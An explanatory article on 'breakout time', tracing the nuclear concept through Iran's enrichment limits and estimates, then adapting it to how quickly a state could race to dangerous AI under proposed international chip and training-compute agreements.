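# Breakout time as a measure of how fast a state could reach dangerous AI capability

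## How breakout time is calculated for a nuclear weapon

In nuclear non-proliferation policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear bomb once it decided to. The term became famous through the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which American negotiators built around a breakout time of one year. Supporters and critics argued about that number for years. Writers on AI governance have since borrowed the term for the time between a state deciding to race for a dangerous AI system and having one, though some doubt that the comparison holds.

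Breakout time measures one part of nuclear latency, which *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) defines as a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) notes that every country has a breakout time, and policymakers like the figure because it gives them a time frame for intervening. Simon Henderson's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, from the Washington Institute, describes breakout as reaching a weapons capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can prevent it.

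Breakout time measures how long a state would need to produce the fissile material for a bomb rather than to build the whole bomb, mostly because producing the material is the most difficult step (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). It is also the step that outsiders can best measure, since inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges.

### One bomb's worth of uranium

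The calculation uses a unit defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The unit is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in the weapon. Uranium for weapons is usually 90% uranium-235, so 25 kg of the isotope is contained in about 27.8 kg of uranium.

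Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound, so fast that the two isotopes partly separate. One centrifuge separates them very little, so engineers link many into cascades. Each cascade splits its feed into an enriched product and a depleted waste called tails.

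Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The formula, which *Another Dirac* (2010) traces to the physicist Paul Dirac, is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), with V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste (or tails) and feed, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. If the feed is natural uranium, the product is 90% uranium-235 and the tails still contain 0.4%, each kilogram of product requires about 288 kg of feed and leaves 287 kg of tails. The formula then gives 170.42 SWU per kilogram of product, the figure Henderson reports from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. *Another Dirac* gives a nearly identical 172.41. At this rate, the 27.8 kg needed for one bomb takes about 4,700 SWU. If the operator lowers the tails to 0.3%, it takes just under 5,400. Olli Heinonen used a round figure between these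 two, 5,000 SWU, in a Washington Institute analysis of March 2015.

The 2015 agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges. At 0.9 SWU a year each, they deliver 4,554 SWU a year, so producing 5,000 SWU takes 13 months. At 1.0 SWU a year each, it takes just under 12 months, which is the well-known one-year breakout time.

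The result depends a good deal on the assumed output of the IR-1, an old centrifuge. The United States put it at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, according to another Washington Institute analysis, while Iran used 0.66, which would lengthen the same calculation to a year and a half. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also arrives at one year, but it assumes a bomb that needs only about 4,000 SWU and centrifuges that produce 0.79 SWU a year, and these two differences offset each other. Its smaller bomb combined with the US output figure would take nine and a half months, while the larger bomb combined with its lower output figure would take fifteen. The agreement on one year was therefore partly luck, and a fair reading of the technical estimates would be roughly nine to eighteen months.

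### Why the agreement capped the stockpile too

Most of the work in enriching uranium comes early. Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach 3.67%, the level suitable for power-reactor fuel, an operator has to remove roughly 810 of the uranium-238 atoms. Going from there to 90% means removing only about 180 more, although the percentages make this second step look larger.

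The table shows the effect for one significant quantity, with 0.4% tails in every case. Henderson gives the first three rates per kilogram. The fourth comes from the same formula, and the remaining columns are calculated by simple arithmetic.

| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one bomb's worth | Time with 5,060 IR-1s at 0.9 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 170.42 | about 4,730 | 12.5 months |
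| Enriched to 3.67% | 63.29 | about 1,760 | 4.6 months |
| Enriched to 19.75% | 17.70 | about 490 | 1.3 months |
| Enriched to 60% | 4.39 | about 120 | 10 days |

On these numbers, 63% of the enrichment work is done by the time the uranium reaches 3.67%. Analysts often put the share at about three quarters, which is also correct under a different assumption about waste. In the Wisconsin Project's calculation, only 955 of 4,000 SWU remain once the uranium is at 3.5%, because an operator with plenty of low-enriched feed can discard tails that still contain 1% uranium-235. This takes more feed but less work. A large stockpile therefore shortens breakout both because the early work is already done and because the operator can reduce the remaining work by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails.

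A limit on centrifuges alone would have achieved little, because breakout time also depends on how enriched the starting uranium is. The Wisconsin Project finds that Iran's permitted 5,060 centrifuges would need 12 months starting from natural uranium, but 2.9 months starting from low-enriched uranium. According to the White House summary of the framework deal, Iran had about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium and would reduce it to 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67%. At that level, 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas contains roughly 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity.

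The permitted stock saves around 800 SWU, which on the table's assumptions shortens breakout from a year to about ten and a half months. *Coming Up Short* is a month-by-month model of a breakout under the agreement's limits. In the model, Iran also adds two cascades a month, has enough 3.67% material by the end of the seventh month, and needs just under two more months to enrich it to 90%. The extra time needed to rearrange the cascades for higher enrichment brings the model's total, "with some hand-waving", close to a year.

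Negotiators could trade one limit against another, up to a point. As Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains, they could hold breakout time steady by allowing more stockpiled material in exchange for fewer centrifuges. The American team was first given the one-year target as guidance, and the caps were then derived from it.

### From a year to a week

Before the interim deal of 2013, US officials and analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Under the JCPOA it was at least a year, and the agreement would have kept it there for a decade. In January 2019, when Iran was still complying in full, the US Director of National Intelligence also put it at about a year.

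The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed its limits. By June 2020 Iran held 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium and was running several hundred advanced centrifuges, whose output analysts knew much less well than the IR-1's. The Arms Control Association reports breakout estimates of three to six months for that point. The estimates fell much further when Iran enriched uranium to higher levels. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, quotes a State Department official's estimate of "as little as one week" from March 2022 and the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of "probably less than one week" from May 2025.

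The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* put breakout time at zero once Iran held 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, because that amount contains slightly more than 25 kg of uranium-235. This met the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity, which covers all uranium enriched to 20% or more. The government estimates were a week rather than zero because they included the time needed to enrich the uranium to 90%.

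State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that a return to the JCPOA's limits would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not back to a full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges in the meantime. Iran could ship out uranium and dismantle machines, but it would keep that experience.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, which left the figures needed to calculate breakout time uncertain. Iran Watch judged it "impossible to predict" how long Iran would now need to enrich enough uranium for a small arsenal. Theoretical estimates ranged from less than a month to several years, depending on how much uranium and equipment Iran could recover. According to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026), by early 2026 the two known operating plants were probably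 out of action and most of the uranium enriched to 60% was probably buried in tunnels at Isfahan. A second air campaign began in February 2026.

Inspectors have not been able to supply the missing figures. The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* that, according to an IAEA document of 13 November 2026, the agency still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The agency also did not know the exact location of a further enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, The Times of Israel reported in *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Breakout time cannot be calculated without a stockpile figure or a count of working centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service's October 2026 update calls the programme's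 status unclear and gives no current breakout time.

News reports often confuse breakout time with the time needed to produce a finished weapon. Before the 2025 strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could enrich the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, citing unnamed sources, reports that after the strikes the agencies raised this estimate to about nine months to a year, and that two months of war in 2026 did not change it.

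### What the figure leaves out

A state can still need a long time to build a weapon after it has enough material. In 2015 US intelligence thought that Iran would need a year for the weapon work and could do it during enrichment, so the total was also about a year. In April 2022, when enrichment would have taken a week, a State Department official still put the weapon work at about a year. The official estimate of the time to a bomb had therefore hardly changed, although breakout time had fallen roughly fiftyfold.

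The fall in breakout time still mattered because it shortened the stage that other governments could watch. The work that follows enrichment is easier to hide and harder to quantify, and estimates of how long it would take differ most. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff spoke of "several months" in March 2023, while a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put it at two years. The IAEA allows one to three weeks to turn pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal bomb components, but it assumes for planning purposes that every facility exists and that the non-nuclear parts are already built and tested.

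The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argued that material for a single bomb would not be much of an achievement, so nominal breakout time is not a meaningful threshold in a real attempt. The Arms Control Association agrees that a state is unlikely to accept the consequences of breaking out for one untested device. This was a good objection in 2015, when each further bomb required many more months of enrichment. It was much weaker by June 2025, when the head of US Central Command testified, as CBS News reported, that Iran could make material for one weapon in a week and for ten in three weeks.

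A more serious problem is that the one-year figure, the best-known number in the debate, assumed that Iran would enrich uranium at its declared plants, which inspectors visited. The US government had assessed that Iran was more likely to use covert plants. Production at secret sites alone would take much longer, according to Defense One, so an agreement that makes the declared route slow and visible still closes off the fastest option. But the secret route gives other states much less warning. Inspectors can see the first moves at a declared plant, which leaves most of the breakout time for a response, while enrichment at a secret plant may go on for months before anyone finds out.

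Past inspections give some evidence of how likely inspectors are to notice a breakout attempt. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the IAEA's older system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes behind them all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. He knows of no major failure under the stronger system that followed. Before and after the JCPOA took effect, while inspectors still had access, US and IAEA officials said they could detect an Iranian attempt by either route.

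Finally, breakout time measures a capacity that a government may never use. As Iran's breakout time fell through 2019 and 2020, its officials announced each step in advance and offered to reverse it in return for sanctions relief, which looks much more like bargaining than a rush to build a bomb. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* recounts that American and Israeli officials later agreed that Iran could break out rapidly but still differed in their assessments. When the bombing of Iran began in June 2025, its breakout time was under a week, but US intelligence had publicly assessed that it was not building a nuclear weapon.

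## What breakout time means for AI

For AI, breakout time is the time from a state's decision to race until it has a specified dangerous capability. Nuclear analysts can use 25 kg of uranium-235 as the endpoint, but no agreed quantity marks the point at which an AI system becomes dangerous. Anyone estimating breakout time for AI therefore has to specify which capability they mean, when they start counting and what the state already has. Analysts who agree about everything else can produce estimates that differ by years because they made these choices differently.

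### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier AI means general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art. Each system is built around a model, which is a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights in a training run, in which computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

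A frontier run needs thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Developers house them in data centres, which also need cooling, fast connections between the chips and a lot of electricity. Computing capacity is usually measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI development, counts capacity in H100-equivalents, so four chips that each have a quarter of an H100's performance count as one H100. This makes different countries' stocks comparable, although the four weaker chips would be harder to use than a single H100.

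Once a training run ends, the developer can copy the weights in far less time than the training took. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A state that already holds a frontier model's weights, or steals them, can skip the training run. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training, which may need much less computing than the original run, or by letting it work longer on each problem. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the extra working time can add capabilities without a new training run.

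Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's outputs, saves a follower some of the work that the stronger model's developer has already done. A cap on the size of training runs therefore does not stop AI from improving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects models to keep improving under such a cap through better data and algorithms. A state that complied with an agreement for five years could begin a breakout from a stronger position than it held when it signed.

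### How the term reached AI policy

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) contains an early use of the term "AI breakout time", though perhaps not the first. Barnett and Scher had not yet settled on a single meaning for it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

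Their glossary defines breakout time as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement. When discussing chip monitoring, they use the term for the time a particular prohibited activity would take, and they ask how long China or North Korea would need to produce an H100-class chip. For a long moratorium, they define it as "the time it takes to succeed once efforts start in earnest". In a world where rivals restrain each other by threatening sabotage, it is how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level, and they argue that rivals must be able to detect and respond to dangerous development faster than that.

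Estimates of breakout time can differ greatly between these definitions. A country that had secretly built a data centre would have completed a prohibited activity but might still be years from a dangerous model. It is clearer to use "breakout time" only for the whole interval up to a capability, and to treat the chip factory and the data centre as steps towards it.

More writers took up the idea in 2026. In July the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, released Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate of how long a secret project would need. In August Daley used "breakout" for a prohibited training run that inspectors might discover too late. A September proposal for a pause, modelled on the Iran deal,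 treated breakout time as the quantity that an agreement should control. In November Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) used game theory to analyse a pause between two rivals, defining a successful breakout as one side's advance that the other fails to answer.

### When the count starts

The decision to race is the natural point from which to count breakout time, because preparation begins then. It is also the starting point that is hardest to assign a date. Other governments may not learn of the decision for months, and officials may enter a race gradually without ever making a single decision. Breakout time counted from the decision is useful for comparing agreements before anyone signs one, but it does not measure how much warning other governments would get.

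A state's withdrawal from an agreement has a public date, and treaties often require notice before it. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement on AI, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. The recommendation considers a state outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to match the signatories and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. With four months' notice, the signatories could be free of the agreement's limit by the time the outsider was ready to train.

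The reasoning is sensible for that case, but four months' notice is less reassuring if the withdrawing state is itself the danger. It could spend those months obtaining chips, preparing a site and designing its model without exceeding a cap on training. Breakout time measured only from the date the withdrawal took effect would leave out this work.

Breakout time counted from the first violation depends on what the agreement forbids. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests monitoring training runs from 10^22 FLOP and prohibiting any run above 10^24. If that cap were the only rule, a state could lawfully build its data centre and do its research, and would first violate the agreement when a run passed 10^24 FLOP. It would then only need to complete the training and some finishing work. MIRI's proposal also includes tracking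 chip inventories, so inspectors could notice a problem earlier.

A state's starting position can change its breakout time as much as the starting date can, just as Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium did. A state that has agreed to stop frontier development may still have chips, data centres, experienced researchers and the weights of its last permitted model. A poorer state outside the agreement may have to obtain almost all of these. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, or by deleting their most capable models and going back to weaker ones, though they think it would be difficult to verify that a country had deleted a model.

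### Where the count stops

Help with mass-casualty biological weapons is probably the easiest proposed endpoint to reach. A system reaches it when it enables someone to carry out an attack that they could not have managed alone. A developer might get there by further training an existing model, in which case the breakout time would not include the large training run. But this endpoint is a poor measure of what a state gains by racing. Barnett and Scher note that expert-level help with biological weapons may make terrorists much more capable without making a comparable difference to states, many of which have their own experts. The endpoint is more useful for deciding which models nobody should release.

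Full automation of AI research means that AI systems can do all the work of improving AI without people. Such a system may be unable to do immediate harm and may not look like a weapon, but it could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors and each generation arrives sooner than the last. Other states might then have little time left to respond. Automation comes in degrees, so the endpoint needs a careful definition. Gan's model, for example, starts from an "Automated Coder" that automates machine-learning engineering, but a state with such a system could still depend on people for other parts of research.

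Superintelligence is the most demanding endpoint. Barnett and Scher define it as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities, including science and war. Few would dispute that a state that could control such a system would have an enormous advantage. But nobody has built one, so any estimate of the time or computing it requires extends a trend well beyond the evidence.

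In Gan's calibration, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from the Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. About 15 of those months pass before the halfway point on Gan's index of capability, so moving the endpoint from halfway to the end would add only about three months to the breakout time. The 18 months are a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative and repeats the main results with 36 months. The 18-month figure also assumes a leading developer whose computing capacity doubles every six months. A state working in secret with a fixed number of chips would presumably need longer.

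Full automation of AI research seems the most useful of these endpoints for measuring a state's breakout. It is demanding enough that reaching it would change a state's position, and other states might still have time to act before the consequences arrived. They would first have to agree on a test for it.

### From chips to a usable model

A state that starts with nothing has to obtain chips, power and a site. It has to do the research that tells it what to train and how. Then it has to train the model and make it usable, which includes further training, testing, connecting the model to other software and running enough copies of it. The state can do much of the research on smaller machines while builders work on the main site, so a simple formula is

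Breakout time = the longer of (building, research) + training + making the model usable

Real projects may overlap the stages more than this, for example by starting to train in a half-finished data centre. Breakout time would be the sum of all four stages if none overlapped, and it can never be shorter than the longest stage.

Unlike nuclear breakout time, the AI figure runs until the state has the finished capability.

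Training is the easiest stage to calculate:

Training time = FLOP required / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data or recovering from faults. AI 2027 gives the H100's marketed performance as about 15,800, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, this is roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

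Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s, achieves 40% utilisation and wants to do a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used this much compute to train Grok 4, the largest run for which it had published an estimate as of September 2025. The chips together deliver 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. With 10,000 H100s, it takes about four years.

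The run size of 5×10^26 FLOP is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous capability requires. A run ten times as large could still not be enough, and a much smaller one could be enough if the state had better methods or started from a stronger model. The table applies the same assumptions to other cases.

| Size of run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
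|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days |
| 5×10^27 FLOP | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |

A state with 100,000 H100s would pass MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP about seven hours into its 145-day training run. Inspectors who could see inside the data centre would have most of the run left to raise the alarm.

The longest times in the table overstate what a determined state would need, because no sensible government would start a four-year run and leave it unchanged. Suppose better methods halved the required computing every year. A state with 10,000 H100s could then wait 18 months, start a run that took about 17 months, and finish in just under three years. The rate of improvement is invented for the example, and a secret project might not have access to the latest methods. But research can shorten training, so an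 analyst cannot safely estimate the two separately.

The building times that Finke cites come on top of the 145 days. If the site takes four months to build and the research is finished by then, training ends just under nine months after the start. If the site takes 12 months, training ends after just under 17. But if the research takes two years, training ends after about 29 months with either building time, so building faster doesn't help. Already having a data centre therefore saves a halting state time only if research would not have delayed training anyway.

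Research is the hardest stage to estimate because analysts have no equivalent of a FLOP total to divide by a rate of work. Researchers cannot know in advance how many ideas or failed experiments it will take to reach a capability that nobody has yet produced. Extra chips help, but probably less than they do with training. Gan assumes, without estimating it from data, that quadrupling the computing devoted to capability research only doubles the pace of progress. If the research stage followed that rule, ten times as many chips would cut training to a tenth of its length and research to about a third. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how much algorithmic progress depends on computing for experiments, and ask whether a shortage of chips might push researchers to find more efficient methods sooner.

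### Open breakout, covert breakout and outsiders

In an open breakout, a state publicly leaves the agreement and races. It can use every chip it owns and recruit researchers openly, so its training time is as short as its resources allow. Other governments know about the attempt from the start and can try to stop it or resume their own development. Suppose a state with 100,000 H100s gave the four months' notice Finke recommends, used those months for research, and began the run of 5×10^26 FLOP on the day the limit stopped applying to it. It would finish training about nine months after its announcement.

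A covert breakout would usually take longer, because a state that wants to appear compliant can use only the computing power that inspectors do not know about or cannot properly check. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the parties to Plan A could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But other states might not learn of the project until near the end. Daley writes that a detection system provides no warning if it detects a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied.

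For a covert breakout, the breakout time can therefore be much longer than the response window, the time in which other states can still act usefully. If a secret project needs four years and inspectors discover it after three, the other states have one year left. If they then need six months to restart their own programmes or agree on another response, they can hesitate for only six months. Gan includes this delay in the model by subtracting the restart time from the time the secret project needs to catch up.

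An outsider is a state that never joined the halt, so it has no date of withdrawal and commits no violation. It may have been working on frontier AI before the others stopped, so it is more useful to measure how far it is behind the leader. The leader's raw lead is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. Finke, for example, uses an estimate of about seven months for the lead of the United States over China. Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. It can be longer than the raw lead because a stopped leader produces nothing new to copy.

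An outsider's progress can also lead a signatory to break out openly. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state, in narrow circumstances, to leave an agreement after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a likely case would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the signatories have. Some critics of a halt argue that this danger would undermine any agreement that some countries refused to join. MIRI replies that a coalition could still deter and detect outsiders' AI programmes if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

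## The view that chips and electricity make breakout slow

Frontier AI takes so many chips and so much electricity that a state without them may need many years to build a dangerous system, however good its researchers are. This is the main reason to expect a long breakout time. The argument is strongest for covert projects and outsiders with few chips, and it does not apply to a state that openly leaves an agreement and keeps its data centres.

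The largest AI clusters are growing quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the leading cluster needed about 300 megawatts of power in March 2025. If the trend continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Other governments would find a site that large hard to miss.

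Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that the United States could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents for an open national project. In 100 days, they could perform about 3×10^29 FLOP. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly 15 years for the same computation.

### The Plan A estimate

The most detailed estimate of a covert breakout comes from the Plan A scenario. The AI Futures Project announced the scenario in *AI 2040*, which calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks that in the scenario's world, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

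In the scenario, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. A government that cheats has only the chips the audit missed. AI development continues more slowly, and the governments try to get most of the improvement from adding chips rather than from better algorithms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, explained the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in late July. He thinks about 99% of the computing useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies, and that nobody could make very rapid progress with the rest. His team worked out how many chips a covert project could obtain and how much power those chips would need, then how fast AI would improve with them.

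The scenario's world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research and development. This roughly continues the forecast in AI 2027, which had 100 million by December 2027 and growth of 2.25 times a year. The team's supplement on covert projects, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance that inspectors find the project later. The scenario's branch about such a project gives it only about 500,000.

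In the scenario, the world pauses in early 2030, about a year before the racing companies would have reached superintelligence, yet the covert project seems to need until about 2044. One baffled reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten years. One of the scenario's authors replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it.

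A rough calculation supports the reply. The open projects use about 100 million H100-equivalents for research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project. If progress were proportional to chips, the covert project would need 200 years to do what the open projects do in one. Under Gan's rule from the previous section, in which four times the computing only doubles the pace, it would need about 14 years, the square root of 200. The close match with 2044 is probably luck, since Gan's rule is an assumption and the AI Futures Project has its own model. But the rule shows how much the answer depends on the size of the hidden stock of chips.

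| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Share of the world's 200 million | Time to do one year of the open projects' work |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (bottom of the supplement's range) | 0.1% | 22 years |
| 500,000 (the scenario's covert project) | 0.25% | 14 years |
| 1.5 million (the supplement's median) | 0.75% | 8 years |
| 2.8 million (top of the range) | 1.4% | 6 years |

By this rule, "more than a decade" is right for the scenario's project but too long for the supplement's median project.

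### What the 1.5% is a share of

In the best-known version of the estimate, Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that a project using the missing 1.5% of chips would take more than a decade. The percentage is ambiguous, because Alexander first applies it to "existing chips", which sounds like the whole world's, and later to China's chips alone.

With 200 million chips in the world, 1.5% would be 3 million, six times as many as the scenario's covert project has. The project's 500,000 chips would be 1.5% of about 33 million, which is a sixth of the world's stock and a plausible size for China's. The percentage therefore most probably refers to China's own chips, though Alexander may have rounded up the 1.4% at the top of the supplement's range, which does refer to the world's.

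If the hidden stock were 3 million chips, the square-root rule would give a little under six years instead of 14. So it is safer to tie the estimate of more than a decade to a stock of 500,000 chips than to any percentage.

Even 500,000 H100-equivalents would be a large project by recent standards. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 500,000 of them would need about 700 megawatts, more than twice the demand of the leading cluster of March 2025. Newer chips would need less power. At the 40% utilisation used earlier, the project could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in 29 days. It is small only compared with what the open projects would have by 2029. The estimate of more than a decade therefore assumes that the last steps before an intelligence explosion need computing on the 2029 scale, either for experiments or for much bigger training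 runs.

The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* says that substantial uncertainty remains about covert projects, an area where "many on our team had different intuitions", and invites others to improve the analysis. Kokotajlo's claim in the interview was also more modest than Alexander's. He said the leftover chips would be too few to pose much of a threat within a couple of years, but that over decades a covert project could do "all sorts of things".

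The deal's start date also matters. In the scenario, it is about a year before AI can automate coding. One author thinks an earlier start would be better still, and that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI could automate coding.

### How the MIRI agreement would lengthen breakout

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would stop progress towards superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training, gather chips into monitored sites and restrict some research. Each measure would lengthen a different part of a breakout.

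MIRI chose its low cap of 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, and setting the cap too high could be disastrous. Some models that anyone can already download took more computation than this to train. MIRI puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. A state under the cap would still have such models, but it could not build anything much better while it complied. This would lengthen breakout by leaving more work to do after the state decided to race. MIRI accepts that the effect would shrink as algorithms and data improved, but the coalition could change the thresholds.

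Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which training runs would require approval and monitoring, and about five years to reach 10^24. An owner who stayed within the limit therefore could not complete a large training run quickly. A state that had moved its chips to monitored sites could break out only by taking them back openly or by using whatever chips it had kept.

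The number of chips that would remain outside is a guess. In a later post on cheating, MIRI suggests 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range happens to equal the size of the covert project in Plan A, but the draft agreement was written for a much smaller world stock of chips. AI 2027's figures imply a stock of roughly 17 million H100-equivalents in November 2025, so MIRI's range runs from less than 0.1% of the world's chips to about 3%. As a share of the world's chips, the top of MIRI's range is less optimistic than the AI Futures Project's figure.

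Limits on chips would slow research less. MIRI cites early work that found researchers had developed and tested about two thirds of recent advances in AI algorithms with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Experiments for about two thirds of the advances also took less than 10^22 FLOP. On these figures, chip limits would block only about a third of algorithmic innovation, even if everyone obeyed them.

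For this reason the agreement would also restrict research that would make AI more capable or efficient, or undermine inspections. Developers who trained a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to show all their code to inspectors, who would check that it used only approved methods. A state could still think of a new method and try it on a few chips, but it could not use its declared data centres to test the method at a larger scale, so it would also need hidden chips for that.

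Inspectors could also track researchers. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. The post's author makes a gut estimate that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about 33% of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped, so two years of research would then take six. This is probably the least reliable number in MIRI's case, and a government serious about racing would try to get those same researchers. MIRI also has not yet precisely defined the research it wants to restrict, and says that enforcement would be harder once AI systems could do much of the research themselves.

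### Few firms can make the chips

A state that loses its chips, or never had many, cannot easily make its own. According to MIRI, a handful of firms control the most difficult steps in the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. Most AI chips use versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need.

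A coalition that included these firms' home governments could count new chips as they left the factory and decide who received them. Most outsiders would have no other supplier. They would have to copy several industries before they could produce a competitive chip, which would take far longer than building a data centre.

This part of the case is weaker for China. Huawei designs AI chips there and SMIC manufactures them, and MIRI acknowledges that this emerging domestic supply chain already makes some notable chips. An agreement would have to put inspectors into Chinese factories as well. If China left the agreement openly, it would still have those factories, although they might make fewer or slower chips than TSMC.

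A covert project that cannot buy new chips will also lose its old ones as they fail. One online commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. MIRI also expects the hidden stock to shrink but knows of no good estimate of how fast. If the average life were five years, 500,000 chips would provide 2.5 million chip-years of computing in total, however long the project lasted. The open projects in the scenario would use 40 times as much in a single year. At that failure rate, a fourteen-year covert project would run out of working chips long before it finished, unless it could replace them or ran them less often. Plan A's estimate may therefore be too short.

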